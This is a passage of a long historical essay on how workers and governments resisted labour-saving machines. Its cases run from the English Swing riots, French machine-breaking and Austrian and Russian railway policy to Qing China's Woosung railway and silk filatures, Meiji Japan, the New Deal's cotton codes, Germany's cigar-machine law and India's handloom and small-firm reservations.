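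Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested this with data on 9,674 parishes. To find the machines, they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine". Advertisements for farms often listed the equipment, and manufacturers named their customers. They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes and added machines recorded in official farming surveys. Their data on the riots came from court records and newspapers.

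Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of parishes with one. With controls for population, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other factors, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

This comparison could still be misleading. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Some unmeasured feature of a parish could have made both machines and riots more likely. The records are also very incomplete, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had an advertisement for one.

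Caprettini and Voth therefore used an instrument, meaning something that affects how many machines a parish has but has no other way of affecting riots. They chose heavy clay soil. Early threshing machines paid only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter land, so a parish with heavy soil had less use for the machines. The calculation has two steps:

- A parish with entirely heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none.
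- It also had 0.218 fewer riots.

If soil affected riots only through machines, one recorded machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034), or 6.6 with regional controls.

Taken literally, this effect is hard to believe, since it is about 20 times the average number of riots in a parish. Unrecorded machines probably account for much of it. If advertisements and surveys recorded only about one machine in nine, as the 36 parishes out of 320 suggest, then each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is still large.

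The bigger question is whether soil affected riots in some other way, for instance because wheat districts already had poorer or angrier labourers. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with heavy and light soils had similar population density, poor relief, shares of farm workers and levels of unrest before 1830. The similarity in earlier unrest is limited evidence, because hardly any parish had a recorded riot before 1830. They also lacked the data to control for Irish immigration or discontent with poor relief. Still, if threshing machines were not a cause, it would be a strange coincidence that wheat areas became riotous only after the machines arrived. Their evidence makes Mokyr's doubts hard to sustain for the Swing riots, but it does not cover the Luddites.

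A labourer who lost his winter work could look for another job or stay and protest. In the half of parishes closest to one of 15 manufacturing centres, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger in the parishes with the most enclosure, where landowners had fenced off common land on which labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because the soil instrument became too weak to use once they split the parishes into groups.

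The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Courts hanged 19 people, nine of them for breaking machines, and transported more than 200 machine-breakers to Australia.

An earlier version of the study, a working paper also called *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. A policy brief with the same title (Caprettini and Voth, 2018) added that farmers in those areas avoided other new machines as well as threshers. Patenting was higher the further a parish lay from the violence, a pattern they didn't find before 1830.

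Caprettini and Voth dropped the sentence about slower adoption and patenting from the abstract of their published 2020 article, and the main text doesn't report the result. They may have cut it for space, since the journal prints short papers, but the finding is best treated as preliminary. Horn offers some independent support, at least for threshing machines, which he reports didn't return to most of southern England in similar numbers for at least a generation.

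### Did poor relief keep the peace?

England also had an unusually generous system for supporting people who lost their work. The Old Poor Law of 1601 gave the destitute a legal claim to help from their parish. As the economic historian George Boyer explains, local overseers paid for this help with a compulsory property tax called the poor rate. In the 1780s England spent about 7.5 times as much per person on relief as France did. Total relief spending rose from about £690,000 in 1751 to £4.1 million in 1803 and £7.9 million in 1817.

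Some contemporaries saw relief as a way to make machines tolerable. In 1797 the social investigator Sir Frederick Morton Eden wrote that labour-saving machines enriched the nation but threw industrious people out of work, and that relief should ease their hardship without stopping the improvement. If this view was wrong, he added, then "the Turks alone are right" to keep out the printing press for the sake of their copyists. Eden was already using the dubious story of the Ottoman press to argue for compensation.

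Greif and Iyigun develop Eden's view into a theory of why England industrialised early in *Social Organizations, Violence & Modern Growth* (2013). They argue that poor relief made people less afraid to try risky new methods, because failure no longer meant destitution, and gave displaced workers less reason to attack whoever had displaced them. Frey draws on the Poor Law in his writing about AI.

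The main evidence comes from *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013), which compares spending on relief in 39 English counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815 with the number of food riots in each county in the years after each date. A county whose spending per head was one standard deviation higher had about half as many food riots. Relief seems to have affected whether a county had any riots, and to have made little difference to their number once rioting had started.

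Food riots are a weak proxy for machine-breaking because the two may respond differently to poor relief. Greif and Iyigun list 101 significant riots and protests between 1770 and 1806, including 21 over food and 13 against new technology. Protests over land and enclosure were more common in counties with more relief. For four of the six dates, the relief figure is the total local tax, of which the poor received only part.

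The result also depends on the years included. With controls for changes that affected all counties at once, the link between more relief and fewer riots is not statistically significant over the full period, but it is if the years from 1816 to 1830 are left out. Within those years, more relief went with more riots. The paper attributes this reversal to population growth, since relief had begun to encourage larger families and so lower wages. An equally simple explanation is that parishes in trouble spent more on their poor. The calming effect is missing in the period that includes the last Luddite attacks and the Swing riots.

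Greif and Iyigun tried to isolate the effect of relief on riots with two instruments, the population each county lost in the Black Death and its area of usable land. Their own tests show that these instruments are weak. In another regression, both variables predict riots even after controlling for relief, which casts doubt on the assumption that they affect riots only through relief.

Their claim about invention has a similar problem. In the abstract of their 2012 paper, they say that food riots reduced innovation, but in the regressions the effect of riots on patents is not statistically significant. Relief is associated with more patents in some of the models, but the patent records they use begin only in 1797, so they don't cover the first two centuries of the Poor Law.

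A little evidence bears directly on machines. In their 2018 brief, Caprettini and Voth reported that threshing machines were less strongly linked to riots in parishes that gave more poor relief. They called this result suggestive, and it too is absent from the main text of the published article.

Relief wasn't enough in Lancashire. Many handloom weavers there had relied on the parish to top up their wages even in the better years around 1820, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*. In 1826, as trade collapsed, crowds attacked 21 factories and smashed about 1,000 power looms. Some Swing rioters drove the overseers of the poor out of their parishes, so the relief system was itself one of their grievances.

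### France after 1789

French workers broke machines on a large scale a generation before the Luddites. On 14 July 1789, as Parisians stormed the Bastille, several hundred woollen workers pushed past the troops guarding Rouen's bridges and destroyed English-style machines in the suburb of Saint-Sever. By the end of the Normandy unrest that autumn, crowds had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, including nearly all those recently bought in Britain or built on British models.

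Horn argues that the revolution made these attacks far more frightening than anything in England. In September 1789 a crowd in Troyes, a textile city south-east of Paris, murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, after placards had accused him of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, although this put at least 800 people out of work. Local firms quietly dropped their plans to buy Arkwright's machines and turned to linen and hand-woven cloth. When some firms tried to introduce jennies in 1791, hundreds of women who spun by hand gathered and stopped them.

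A commission in the Norman town of Yvetot recommended switching from cotton to linen because linen needed no new machinery. In 1792 officials in Amiens endorsed limiting the number of textile machines in their region. Jacques Sauvade, whose metalworking shop in Saint-Étienne a crowd had burned down, spent two years asking for compensation and got 1,500 livres, less than a third of what he had invested. He eventually moved his business to a quieter but less suitable town in the Vosges. Hargreaves, by contrast, had moved to Nottinghamshire, a county known for its machine-breakers. Horn takes this as a sign that English inventors trusted the state to protect them.

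Troyes is a strong case on the four questions for judging historical examples. The ban happened, it was meant to prevent more unrest, and British cotton firms pulled further ahead while it lasted. Serious investment in machinery resumed only around 1800, under Napoleon. But only one frightened city imposed the ban, while the national government was supporting machine owners. In 1791 it ordered compensation for people whose machines rioters had broken.

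Charles Ballot, who wrote a history of mechanisation in French industry, concluded that hostile workers had not seriously hindered the introduction of machines. Frank Manuel, who studied French Luddism, agreed. Both could point out that courts punished rioters severely and that workers almost stopped breaking machines after 1791. Horn replies that this overlooks the manufacturers who never bought a machine because they remembered 1789. If fear kept manufacturers from buying machines, there would be few riots to count, which makes his claim plausible but hard to test.

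France also had other reasons to fall behind. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the jenny paid for itself in England, where wages were high, but not in France, where spinners earned much less. Horn himself lists war, smuggling and shortages of raw materials and skilled labour as the main obstacles after 1800. Fear of revolt probably explains why Troyes and parts of Normandy stopped buying machines in the early 1790s, but it is a much weaker explanation for the whole gap between the two countries in 1815, which Horn puts at about a generation. According to a 2012 review of his later book, *The Path Not Taken* (2006), Horn judged the Revolution's overall effect on French economic development to be positive.

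### Why Parliament chose the machines

The Lancashire magistrates defended machinery by citing foreign competition, which was a good argument for cotton but not for threshing. A farmer in Kent had to thresh his wheat in Kent, and French rivals would have gained little if he had gone back to the flail. Some magistrates in 1830 therefore gave way and advised farmers to stop using the machines. In December the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told them to stop giving this advice, because the law protected threshing machines like any other property. Ministers were defending property and their own authority, and they would presumably have defended a cotton mill for the same reasons even without foreign competition.

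Britain and France both used force against rioters. After a single night's violence in Rouen in August 1789, French authorities hanged six rioters and placed cannon to cover the routes into the city. But British officials had less to fear afterwards. Ministers had an army that obeyed them, and crowds mostly attacked property and left officials alive. In Troyes, the men who banned the machines had just seen a crowd kill their mayor. The landowners who controlled Parliament also had little fear that mill-owners would unseat them, so the political replacement effect was probably weak in Britain as well.

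Poor relief can't explain why Parliament switched to supporting machinery, because the Poor Law had coexisted with the old restrictions on machinery for two centuries. Relief may have made the change easier in the 1770s and 1780s, when spending on it was rising and the evidence that it reduced unrest is strongest. By the time of the Swing riots, Parliament was relying mainly on troops and courts.

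In 1834 Parliament replaced the Old Poor Law with a new one that cut payments sharply, as Clark and Page note in *Welfare reform, 1834*. This was less than four years after the Swing riots, so most members can't have believed that generous relief kept the machines safe. Workers protested against the new law, but they did not return to breaking machines on anything near the earlier scale. By then the cotton towns were hiring. If the parishes near manufacturing centres in 1830 are any guide, those jobs may have protected the machines more than relief or soldiers did.

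## Railways and factories in Austria, Russia, China and Japan, 1800–1900

Francis I of Austria, who ruled from 1792 to 1835, felt more threatened by factories than Britain's landowners did. French revolutionaries had guillotined his aunt, Marie Antoinette, and he and his officials associated factories with crowds of propertyless workers who might do the same in Vienna. Nicholas I of Russia began his reign in December 1825 by turning cannon on mutinous troops in St Petersburg. Acemoglu and Robinson use both men as main examples of their political replacement effect. Both emperors' fear is well documented, but they blocked much less than later writers suggest.

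### What Francis and Nicholas restricted

In 1802 Francis's government banned new factories from opening in Vienna, though it lifted the ban within about ten years. The historian Herman Freudenberger, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, found that high officials opposed large enterprises and wanted to keep the population on the land because they thought industrial workers would carry revolutionary ideas. Revolution wasn't their only worry, since officials also complained about the price of housing and firewood in the capital.

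The evidence on railways is weaker. The usual proof is the historian Jerome Blum's 1943 claim that Francis said he refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". The equally popular line about railways as carriers of "the dreaded revolution" comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, writing in 1970, not from an Austrian official.

Francis did license a horse-drawn railway in 1824, between Budweis in Bohemia and Linz on the Danube, which opened in full in 1832. Only steam railways had to wait for his death, not all railways, as Acemoglu and Robinson write. His successor licensed a steam line running north from Vienna in 1836, and its first stretch opened in 1837, a year before Berlin had a railway. In 1841 the government adopted a plan for the state to build the main lines itself, although Acemoglu and Robinson write that it kept to the old policy under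 Metternich, the chancellor who dominated it until 1848. Francis's refusal delayed steam railways in Austria by perhaps five years, counting from 1830, when the line from Liverpool to Manchester showed that they could be profitable.

Russia built at least three railway lines under Nicholas I, not just one as Acemoglu and Robinson say. A 17-mile line from St Petersburg to the palace at Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837, a line from Warsaw to the Austrian border was finished by 1848, and the 400-mile line from St Petersburg to Moscow opened in 1851. Nicholas ordered the Moscow line in 1842 against the advice of most of his ministers, including his finance minister, Count Kankrin, who complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel" and a restless spirit. Writers often quote this remark to show why Russia had no railways, even though Nicholas overruled Kankrin.

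Nicholas was stricter about factories in cities. In 1849, a year after revolutions had broken out across Europe, his government banned new spinning mills and iron foundries in Moscow and required other kinds of factory to seek the governor's permission. But it kept high tariffs that protected Russian manufacturers, and cotton spinning grew quickly in the 1840s using English machines. Nicholas seems to have wanted a cotton industry without a large concentration of its workers in Moscow.

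### Mountains, rivers and money

Both empires nevertheless fell far behind in railways, as these approximate figures for miles of line open show:

| | 1850 | 1860 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 6,100 | 9,100 | 13,400 |
| German states | 3,600 | 6,900 | 11,700 |
| Austrian Empire (Austria-Hungary from 1867) | 1,000 | 2,800 | 6,000 |
| Russia | 300 | 1,000 | 6,700 |

In 1850, the German states had a population similar to Austria's but more than three times as much railway track. Fear of revolution can't explain that gap by itself, because Prussia's rulers feared revolution too. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves quote a historian who calls the Prussian authorities "notoriously suspicious of the railways at the outset".

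Geography explains part of Austria's lag. The Alps stood between Vienna and the empire's main port at Trieste, and no railway crossed the Semmering pass until 1854. Much of the empire's coal lay far from its iron, and the Danube flowed east, away from the richest markets. The state was also short of money. It went bankrupt in 1811, and in the 1850s it began selling the railways it had built to private investors, many of them French. Historians agree less than Acemoglu and Robinson suggest when they call it the consensus that state opposition was the main cause of slow Austrian growth. The economic historians David Good and John Komlos both find steady industrial growth in the empire well before 1848, which would be unlikely if the government had succeeded in stopping the economy from developing.

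In Russia, distances were enormous, most people were poor peasants with little reason to buy a ticket, and barges already carried grain cheaply when the rivers weren't frozen. Serfdom also tied about a third of the population to private landlords. Kankrin, the finance minister, doubted that railways would repay their cost, an ordinary objection in a country with so little capital.

Nicholas's son and successor, Alexander II, wanted railways, and in 1857 he chartered a company, financed largely from abroad, to build about 2,500 miles of them. The company ran out of money and finished less than half. Russia still had only about 1,000 miles of track in 1860, and rapid building began in the second half of that decade, once the state guaranteed investors' returns more generously. This delay under a tsar who wanted railways suggests that money had been a bigger obstacle than political fear.

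### Defeat in Crimea and in Bohemia

Alexander's change of policy followed the Crimean War of 1853–56, in which Russia lost to Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire on its own territory. Russia had no railway south of Moscow, so its army depended on slow carts that often got stuck in the mud of the steppe. The British, who had come by sea, laid a short railway from their harbour at Balaklava to the siege lines in a few weeks in 1855. This is one of the few cases in which the harm from lacking a technology is easy to trace, because a line to the Black Sea would have let Russia move men and shells to Sevastopol much faster.

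It is less clear whether Nicholas's fears were to blame for the missing line. He had put his money into the route from St Petersburg to Moscow, and by the time of the war he had begun another towards Warsaw. A tsar with no fear of railways might have built the same two lines first, since they linked his three largest cities. Defeat did make the government treat the problem more urgently. It also helped persuade Alexander to free the serfs in 1861, which was much more dangerous than building railways for a ruler who depended on landlords.

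Austria's turning point came from inside the empire, when revolution in 1848 drove Metternich from office and ended the peasants' remaining labour duties to their lords. Eduard März, an Austrian economic historian whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite, dates the start of Austria's industrial age to the 1850s, after the old regime had gone. By then the restored monarchy had some evidence that railways, which were expected to bring revolution, could help suppress it. In 1849 Nicholas sent troops part of the way by rail to help Austria crush the rebellion in Hungary.

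The empire's track nearly tripled in the 1850s, before Austria's major defeats of that period. Officials had spent years drafting a law to take most trades out of the guilds' control, and defeat by France and Piedmont in 1859 probably hurried them into issuing it that December. In 1866 Prussia brought up its armies on five railway lines and beat Austria in Bohemia, while the Austrians relied mainly on one line north from Vienna. Prussia clearly gained from Austria's thin network, but Francis had been dead for 31 years by then, and his few years of refusing railways explain very little of why the network was thin.

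### The Woosung railway

In China, the Qing government bought a working railway and tore it up. In 1876 the British trading firm Jardine, Matheson & Co. opened a nine-mile light railway from Shanghai towards Woosung, where ocean-going ships anchored. The firm had acquired the land for a road and never got the government's permission for a railway. That August a train killed a man on the track, and British diplomats negotiated a settlement for the Qing government to buy the line for 285,000 taels of silver and take possession after a year. The government made the last payment in October 1877, closed the line and had the track removed.

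Qing officials who opposed railways argued that they would help foreign armies advance, disturb *feng-shui* (the spiritual forces believed to run through the landscape), offend officials and peasants, and destroy the livelihoods of common people (Pong 1973, *Confucian Patriotism and the Destruction of the Woosung Railway, 1877*). Boatmen, carters and porters did stand to lose work. Pong complains that historians long failed to take these reasons seriously, even though officials had debated railway policy in exactly these terms.

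In the Woosung case, however, foreign control probably mattered most. The line was too short to put many porters out of work, but officials could not overlook that foreigners had built it on Chinese soil without asking. Bodies and Structures 2.0's *China's First Railroads* lists the throne's lack of consent as one reason for scrapping the line, along with worries about the political and economic effects of railways. China had lost two wars to Britain since 1839, so officials had good reason to worry about who would control a route inland from the coast.

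Governor-general Shen Baozhen, who ordered the removal, was a reformer who had run a modern naval dockyard. He had the rails shipped to Taiwan to build a railway under Chinese control, but the money for rebuilding never came and the materials rusted. *Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway* (Wang, 2015) therefore emphasizes the Qing government's inability to fund capital-intensive projects. On this reading, Shen meant to relocate the railway, and it was lost for lack of money.

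The court in Beijing was more hostile to railways than Shen was. According to *Eisenbahn/Kultur* (2004), a volume on railways and culture, it tolerated and even supported modernisation in the provinces but resisted railways until the 1890s. The *Directory and Chronicle 1909* (1909) records that trains returned between Shanghai and Woosung on 1 September 1898, as part of a longer line towards Soochow that the throne had approved in late 1895. This one route was therefore delayed by about 21 years.

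### The riot at Nanhai

Fear for livelihoods mattered much more in the silk districts of Guangdong, in the south. Women there had made raw silk at home by reeling, which means unwinding several cocoons, each a single long thread, together in hot water. In 1873 Chen Qiyuan, a merchant who had made his money in Vietnam, opened a steam filature (a reeling factory) in his home village in Nanhai county. The steam only heated the water, and women still turned the reels with their feet, but the steady heat made the thread more even. Chen wrote that a worker who had managed ten threads the old way could now manage sixty.

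Weavers, who bought raw silk to make cloth, eventually attacked the filatures. *近代珠三角缫丝业技术变革与社会变迁* (张, 2007), a study of technical change in the Guangdong silk industry, traces the attacks to a shortage of raw silk. In 1881 the silk harvest around Shanghai was poor and the merchant Hu Xueyan was hoarding what there was, so European and American buyers turned to Guangdong. They bought so much of the local hand-reeled silk that Nanhai's weavers had nothing to weave. The filatures were an obvious target because they sold almost entirely abroad. On 5 October 1881, between two and three thousand weavers from a guild destroyed the machines at one filature. They then set out to wreck Chen's, and people on both sides died.

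Officials suppressed the rioters, then gave them much of what they wanted by banning machine reeling and closing every filature in the areas where many weavers were out of work. Chen moved his business to Portuguese-ruled Macau. In this case officials did block the technology, evidently to preserve domestic order.

The filatures were only partly responsible for the weavers' trouble. Machine-reeled silk made up just 13% of Guangdong's raw silk exports even in the year after the riot, so the surge in foreign buying caused most of the immediate harm. The weavers did have a longer-term grievance, because factory silk sold for at least 50% more than ordinary silk and local workshops couldn't afford it. The women who had reeled by hand, whose work the machines took over, often did well. By the early twentieth century a filature worker could earn about 200 silver dollars a year, slightly more than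 a farming family of five needed to live on.

The ban didn't last. Guangdong exported about 76 tonnes of machine-reeled silk in 1882–83 and 208 tonnes two years later, when it made up over half of the province's raw silk exports. By 1894 the delta had 75 steam filatures. Chen helped calm the weavers by designing a cheap treadle machine, heated with charcoal, that made silk they could afford. He brought his factory back from Macau in 1891.

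Local politics explains much of this quick recovery. Guangdong's filatures stood in villages, and roughly half of the eleven that existed before 1881 belonged to men who had passed the provincial civil service examination. They had influence with the magistrates who were supposed to keep the factories shut. Village kinship groups also profited by renting out buildings. When Chen's firm tried to drive its reels by steam in about 1892, the main opposition came from its own workers, women who found treadles easier to control, and after two years the firm went back to treadles. 张 suspects that the women could win because their kin dominated the villages, which is plausible but unproven.

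### Shanghai's silk merchants

Silk-reeling factories around Shanghai had less powerful supporters and richer opponents. Jardine, Matheson opened one there in 1861, but it needed cocoons from the countryside, and the silk guilds that controlled the cocoon trade tried to cut off its supply. The factory's manager, John Major, wrote that opponents had bribed officials, burned buildings and put the Chinese who helped him in chains. The factory lost money throughout and closed in 1870.

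By 1882 several new filatures (silk-reeling factories) had opened. The silk merchants petitioned again, and that September officials ordered two foreign-owned filatures to close, Ma recounts in *Between Cottage and Factory*. The British and American authorities in Shanghai refused to enforce the order, but the owners' share prices collapsed. In 1883 Li Hongzhang, the most powerful official in the empire, let the filatures stay open, partly because the government could now tax their cocoons. 张 stresses this fiscal motive. Silk that left through Shanghai's filatures escaped duties that provincial governments relied on, and by 1895 Zhejiang province charged a duty of 12 silver dollars per picul (about 60 kg) of cocoons. In this case officials were protecting their own income and their allies', although they spoke of protecting the common people.

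Guangdong had banned filatures outright after a riot, yet by the 1890s machine-reeled silk made up about 89% of its raw silk exports, on Ma's figures. The share was 70% in Japan and only 16% in the Lower Yangzi region around Shanghai, which had taxed filatures and left the guilds in control of raw materials. Japan gained most. It exported a third as much raw silk as China in 1873 but had overtaken it by 1905. Ma blames China's lag on expensive borrowing, poor access to foreign skills and the general difficulty of doing business there. Official obstruction was part of that difficulty, but nobody has measured how large a part.

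### Japan pays off its warriors

Japan faced the same foreign powers but chose differently. After Commodore Perry's warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and several great lords began buying foreign ships and guns and building their own. Rebels overthrew the shogunate in 1868 and ruled in the name of the Meiji emperor. Acemoglu and Robinson cite a historian who thinks the losing side would have followed similar policies had it won, since both sides were military oligarchies that wanted a stronger central government.

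The new government opened an 18-mile railway between Tokyo and Yokohama in 1872. British engineers built it and a loan raised in London paid for part of it, but the Japanese state owned the line, so it avoided the foreign ownership that had doomed the railway at Woosung. The government also opened a large French-designed silk-reeling mill at Tomioka that year. Many of its first workers were daughters of samurai. The mill lost money, but it trained women who went on to teach others.

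The samurai were the most dangerous group to lose out from Japan's reform. They and their families were about one in twenty people, and each household received a hereditary stipend. Together the stipends took up around a third of government spending. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, which gave commoners with rifles the work that had justified the stipends. In 1876 it banned most samurai from wearing swords and compulsorily converted their stipends into interest-bearing bonds. About 310,000 people received bonds worth some 174 million yen. The political reform displaced the samurai more than any single machine did, so they are only a loose parallel for weavers or clerks.

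The compensation was uneven. Great lords received fortunes, and several put their bonds into a bank that helped finance Japan's first large private railway company. Ordinary samurai often received too little interest to live on, and inflation soon reduced its value. After several smaller revolts, Saigō Takamori, a hero of the 1868 revolution, led the samurai of Satsuma in the south-west against the government he had helped create in early 1877. The new, largely conscript army took about seven months to defeat him, at a cost of over 40 million yen, most of a year's government revenue. The payments didn't prevent rebellion, though they may have kept most samurai from joining Saigō.

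### Whether defeat changed policy

When Japan and China went to war in 1894, Japan had about 2,100 miles of railway and China fewer than 300. Japan won within nine months. The 1895 peace treaty gave foreigners the right to open factories in China's treaty ports, so officials could no longer refuse them. The throne approved a series of railways, and by 1911 China had nearly 6,000 miles of track. Foreign powers built and ran a large share of it, much as opponents of the Woosung line had feared.

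But the reversal had begun before the war. In 1881 a coal company opened a short railway at Tangshan, in the north, which Li Hongzhang protected and later had extended to Tianjin. In 1889 the government approved in principle a trunk line from near Beijing to Hankou, then delayed it for lack of money. 张 dates the change in silk policy to 1887, when Li and other reformers persuaded the government to encourage private filatures, and the government told Zhejiang to send people to study those in Guangdong. Elman (2004), in *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms*, describes a long dispute among historians over whether China's reforms after 1865 had already failed by the time of the war. His title suggests a risk of hindsight in this kind of history, since China's defeat made everything it had done beforehand look like failure.

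China's earlier wars also count against the idea that defeat stops governments from blocking new technology. Britain beat China in 1842, and British and French troops entered Beijing and burned the emperor's summer palace in 1860, but neither defeat led China to build a railway. Japan reformed without losing a major war, after seeing what had happened to China and suffering minor bombardments of its own coast. Looking only at Russia after 1856 and China after 1895, when reform did follow defeat, therefore makes the link between the two seem stronger than it was.

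Military defeat seems to have sped up railway building mainly by strengthening people who already wanted railways. Alexander II had half-built lines and plans on file, and Chinese reformers in 1895 had been arguing for trunk lines for years. China had hardly any such people in office when it lost the First Opium War in 1842. The Crimean War and China's war with Japan probably brought railways forward by some years, perhaps by a decade or more in China, where the court had resisted longest. In Austria, building was already speeding up before the country's defeats.

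## Protecting jobs from machines in the twentieth century

By the 1930s most adults in the industrial countries could vote and millions belonged to unions, so workers no longer had to smash machines to get a government's attention. Governments also had more precise tools than an emperor's edict. They regulated working hours, licensed factories and enforced agreements between employers and unions, and could use any of these powers to slow the adoption of a machine.

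### Machine hours in the Depression

In June 1933 the US Congress let each industry write a "code of fair competition", which became law once President Roosevelt approved it. The National Recovery Administration (NRA) supervised these codes, which came to cover about 95% of industrial workers, according to the North Carolina History Project's *National Recovery Administration*.

The cotton mills' code came first. Time's *INDUSTRY* reported that it set a 40-hour week and a $12 minimum weekly wage for workers, and limited machines to two 40-hour shifts, or 80 hours a week. Many Southern mills had been running day and night. Mills needed a certificate from the NRA to add looms or spindles, but not to replace existing ones. The NRA's official volumes, *Codes of Fair Competition*, list an order of December 1933 that cut machine hours in silk mills. Further orders that winter limited makers of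 carded yarn, fine goods and wide bed sheeting.

These limits were mainly meant to stop mills from making more cloth than they could sell. The mills' trade association had campaigned against night work before Roosevelt took office, because the extra cloth pushed prices down. The 40-hour week did spread the available work among more people, but workers lost pay when mills had to stop their machines for additional hours. The code also failed to prevent the "stretch-out", in which managers gave each weaver more looms to mind. Both grievances contributed to the national textile strike of September 1934, when about 400,000 workers walked out.

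Congress had limited the act to two years, and the Supreme Court struck down the codes in May 1935, a few weeks before it was due to expire. Economists still disagree about how the codes affected the economy. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian estimated in 2004 that New Deal policies to raise wages and restrain competition explain about 60% of the gap between actual output and its earlier trend. Gauti Eggertsson argued in 2012 that the same policies helped the recovery by stopping prices from falling. Neither study isolates the effect of the limits on machines, and those limits are a poor example of protecting workers from displacement.

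### Germany's hand-rolled cigars

Germany's restriction on cigar-making machines was a much clearer attempt to save jobs. In 1929, the part of Baden between Offenburg and Emmendingen had 263 tobacco plants with about 13,000 workers, a tenth of the German cigar industry's workforce. Swedish and Dutch firms were by then exporting machines that could replace many of these workers. The Nazi government restricted such machines by a law of 15 July 1933, both to save jobs and for the propaganda value of doing so, according to *Station*, an audio guide to the region's Oberrheinisches Tabakmuseum Mahlberg.

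The Nazis were divided over machinery. In *The Third Reich in Power*, Evans describes the hostility of party economists such as Gottfried Feder, who thought mechanisation destroyed jobs. The engineer Fritz Todt tried to counter this view by proposing big construction schemes such as the motorways. In the cigar industry, the opponents of mechanisation prevailed.

About six million Germans were out of work when Hitler took power, but by 1938 employers were short of labour. The law survived that shortage, the war and the Nazi state. By the 1950s it worked as a licensing system, at least in Westphalia. *Zigarrenfabrik Niemann und Tintelnot in Vlotho*, a file from 1951 to 1958 in the Landesarchiv Nordrhein-Westfalen, belongs to a series of official files on permits for cigar-bunching machines. The many small workshops of the Upper Rhine, often with only 10 to 20 workers, still made cigars almost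 entirely by hand, according to museum-digital, an online catalogue of museum objects.

Before it lifted the restriction, West Germany paid weak tobacco manufacturers to close, giving tax relief from June 1956 to those that wound up their businesses. The number of working firms fell from 1,672 to 670 in about 18 months, but employment fell by only 4.8% because most of the firms that closed were tiny. The federal statistics office thought other tobacco firms, which needed workers, had probably hired those who lost their jobs (Statistisches Bundesamt's *Das Tabakgewerbe einschließlich des Tabakhandels im I. Rechnungshalbjahr 1957* (1958)).

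Parliament repealed the law on 9 December 1958. Specialist cigar firms employed 44,570 people the following March, about 9% fewer than a year earlier. Cigar sales had fallen by about 8% over the same period, according to Statistisches Bundesamt's *Das Tabakgewerbe einschließlich des Tabakhandels im 2. Rechnungshalbjahr 1958* (1960), which suggests that weaker demand, more than newly installed machines, reduced employment. Germans were switching to cigarettes, and the tobacco industry now sold nearly 14 cigarettes for every cigar.

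This shift also makes it hard to say how much harm the law did. The museum blames the law for German firms' failure to keep up with European competitors, and says that the surviving firms had to start with second-hand machines from abroad. Of the 77 producers in Upper Baden's cigar association in 1955, 58 took the government's money and closed. Some of them would surely have closed anyway as smokers' tastes changed. The law probably preserved thousands of jobs during the slump, but nobody seems to have counted them, and it stayed in force for some 20 years after the slump ended.

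### Looms and small factories in India

When India became independent in 1947, millions of its people wove by hand, and there was almost no public support for anyone who lost that work. Its planners wanted to spend scarce capital on steel and heavy machinery, and they reasoned that handlooms and workshops could supply everyday goods while employing people the new heavy industries couldn't. This was a respectable argument for a poor country, since protected jobs took the place of unemployment pay that the state could not have afforded.

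The government reserved certain kinds of cloth for handlooms from 1950 and taxed mill cloth from 1953 to subsidise hand production. In 1956 it largely froze the number of looms in the mills. A 1985 law, still in force, reserved 22 types of textile for handlooms, a number later reduced to 11.

The mills' share of India's cloth production fell from about four fifths in the early 1950s to less than 5% by the mid-2000s. Most of the market they lost went to powerlooms, electric looms in small workshops that escaped many of the taxes and labour laws binding on the mills. A government committee estimated in 1974 that each powerloom put six handlooms out of work. So the policy protected hand weavers from the mills but exposed them to competition from powerloom workshops, much as town bans on the ribbon loom had sent the work to villages. India's handloom census still counted about 6.5 million workers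 in 1995 and about 3.5 million in 2019–20, which suggests that protection slowed the decline, though many of those weavers were very poor.

In 1967 India began reserving products for small firms, starting with 47 and passing 800 by the end of the 1980s. To qualify, a firm had to keep the value of its plant and machinery under a ceiling, which discouraged mechanisation even though the rule didn't mention any particular machine. By 2000 the ceiling was 10 million rupees, then about $220,000. A small firm that invested beyond it had to stop making the reserved product, unless it agreed to export much of its output. Large firms already making the product could continue but not expand.

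Economists have good evidence on the harm from this protection because the government removed products from the list at different times. They can compare firms whose products had just lost protection with firms whose products were still on the list. Most removals came between 1997 and 2007, and the last 20 products came off in 2015. *In with the Big, Out with the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) found that employment and wages grew faster in districts more exposed to the removals. The growth came from larger firms that the limits had held back. *When Protection Ends* (Pahurkar and Soundararajan, 2026) found that product quality also rose, again mainly among larger and more productive firms.

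A rule meant to create jobs therefore seems to have reduced their number, at least by the 2000s. It may not have done so in 1967, when India had fewer large firms able to expand and a much more closed economy. Manuel García-Santana and Josep Pijoan-Mas estimated in 2014 that abolishing all the reservations would have raised output per worker by about 3%. That is a large gain from repealing one policy, though small compared with the gap between India and richer countries. The estimate leaves out export markets that India might have won, which the economist Arvind Panagariya considers a major part of the loss.

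### Computers in Indian banks and insurance

Clerks had more bargaining power than weavers because they worked for large state-owned employers and belonged to strong unions. By their union's account, staff of the Life Insurance Corporation guarded an office building in Calcutta day and night in the late 1960s to keep a computer out. The corporation put off using the computer there for years.

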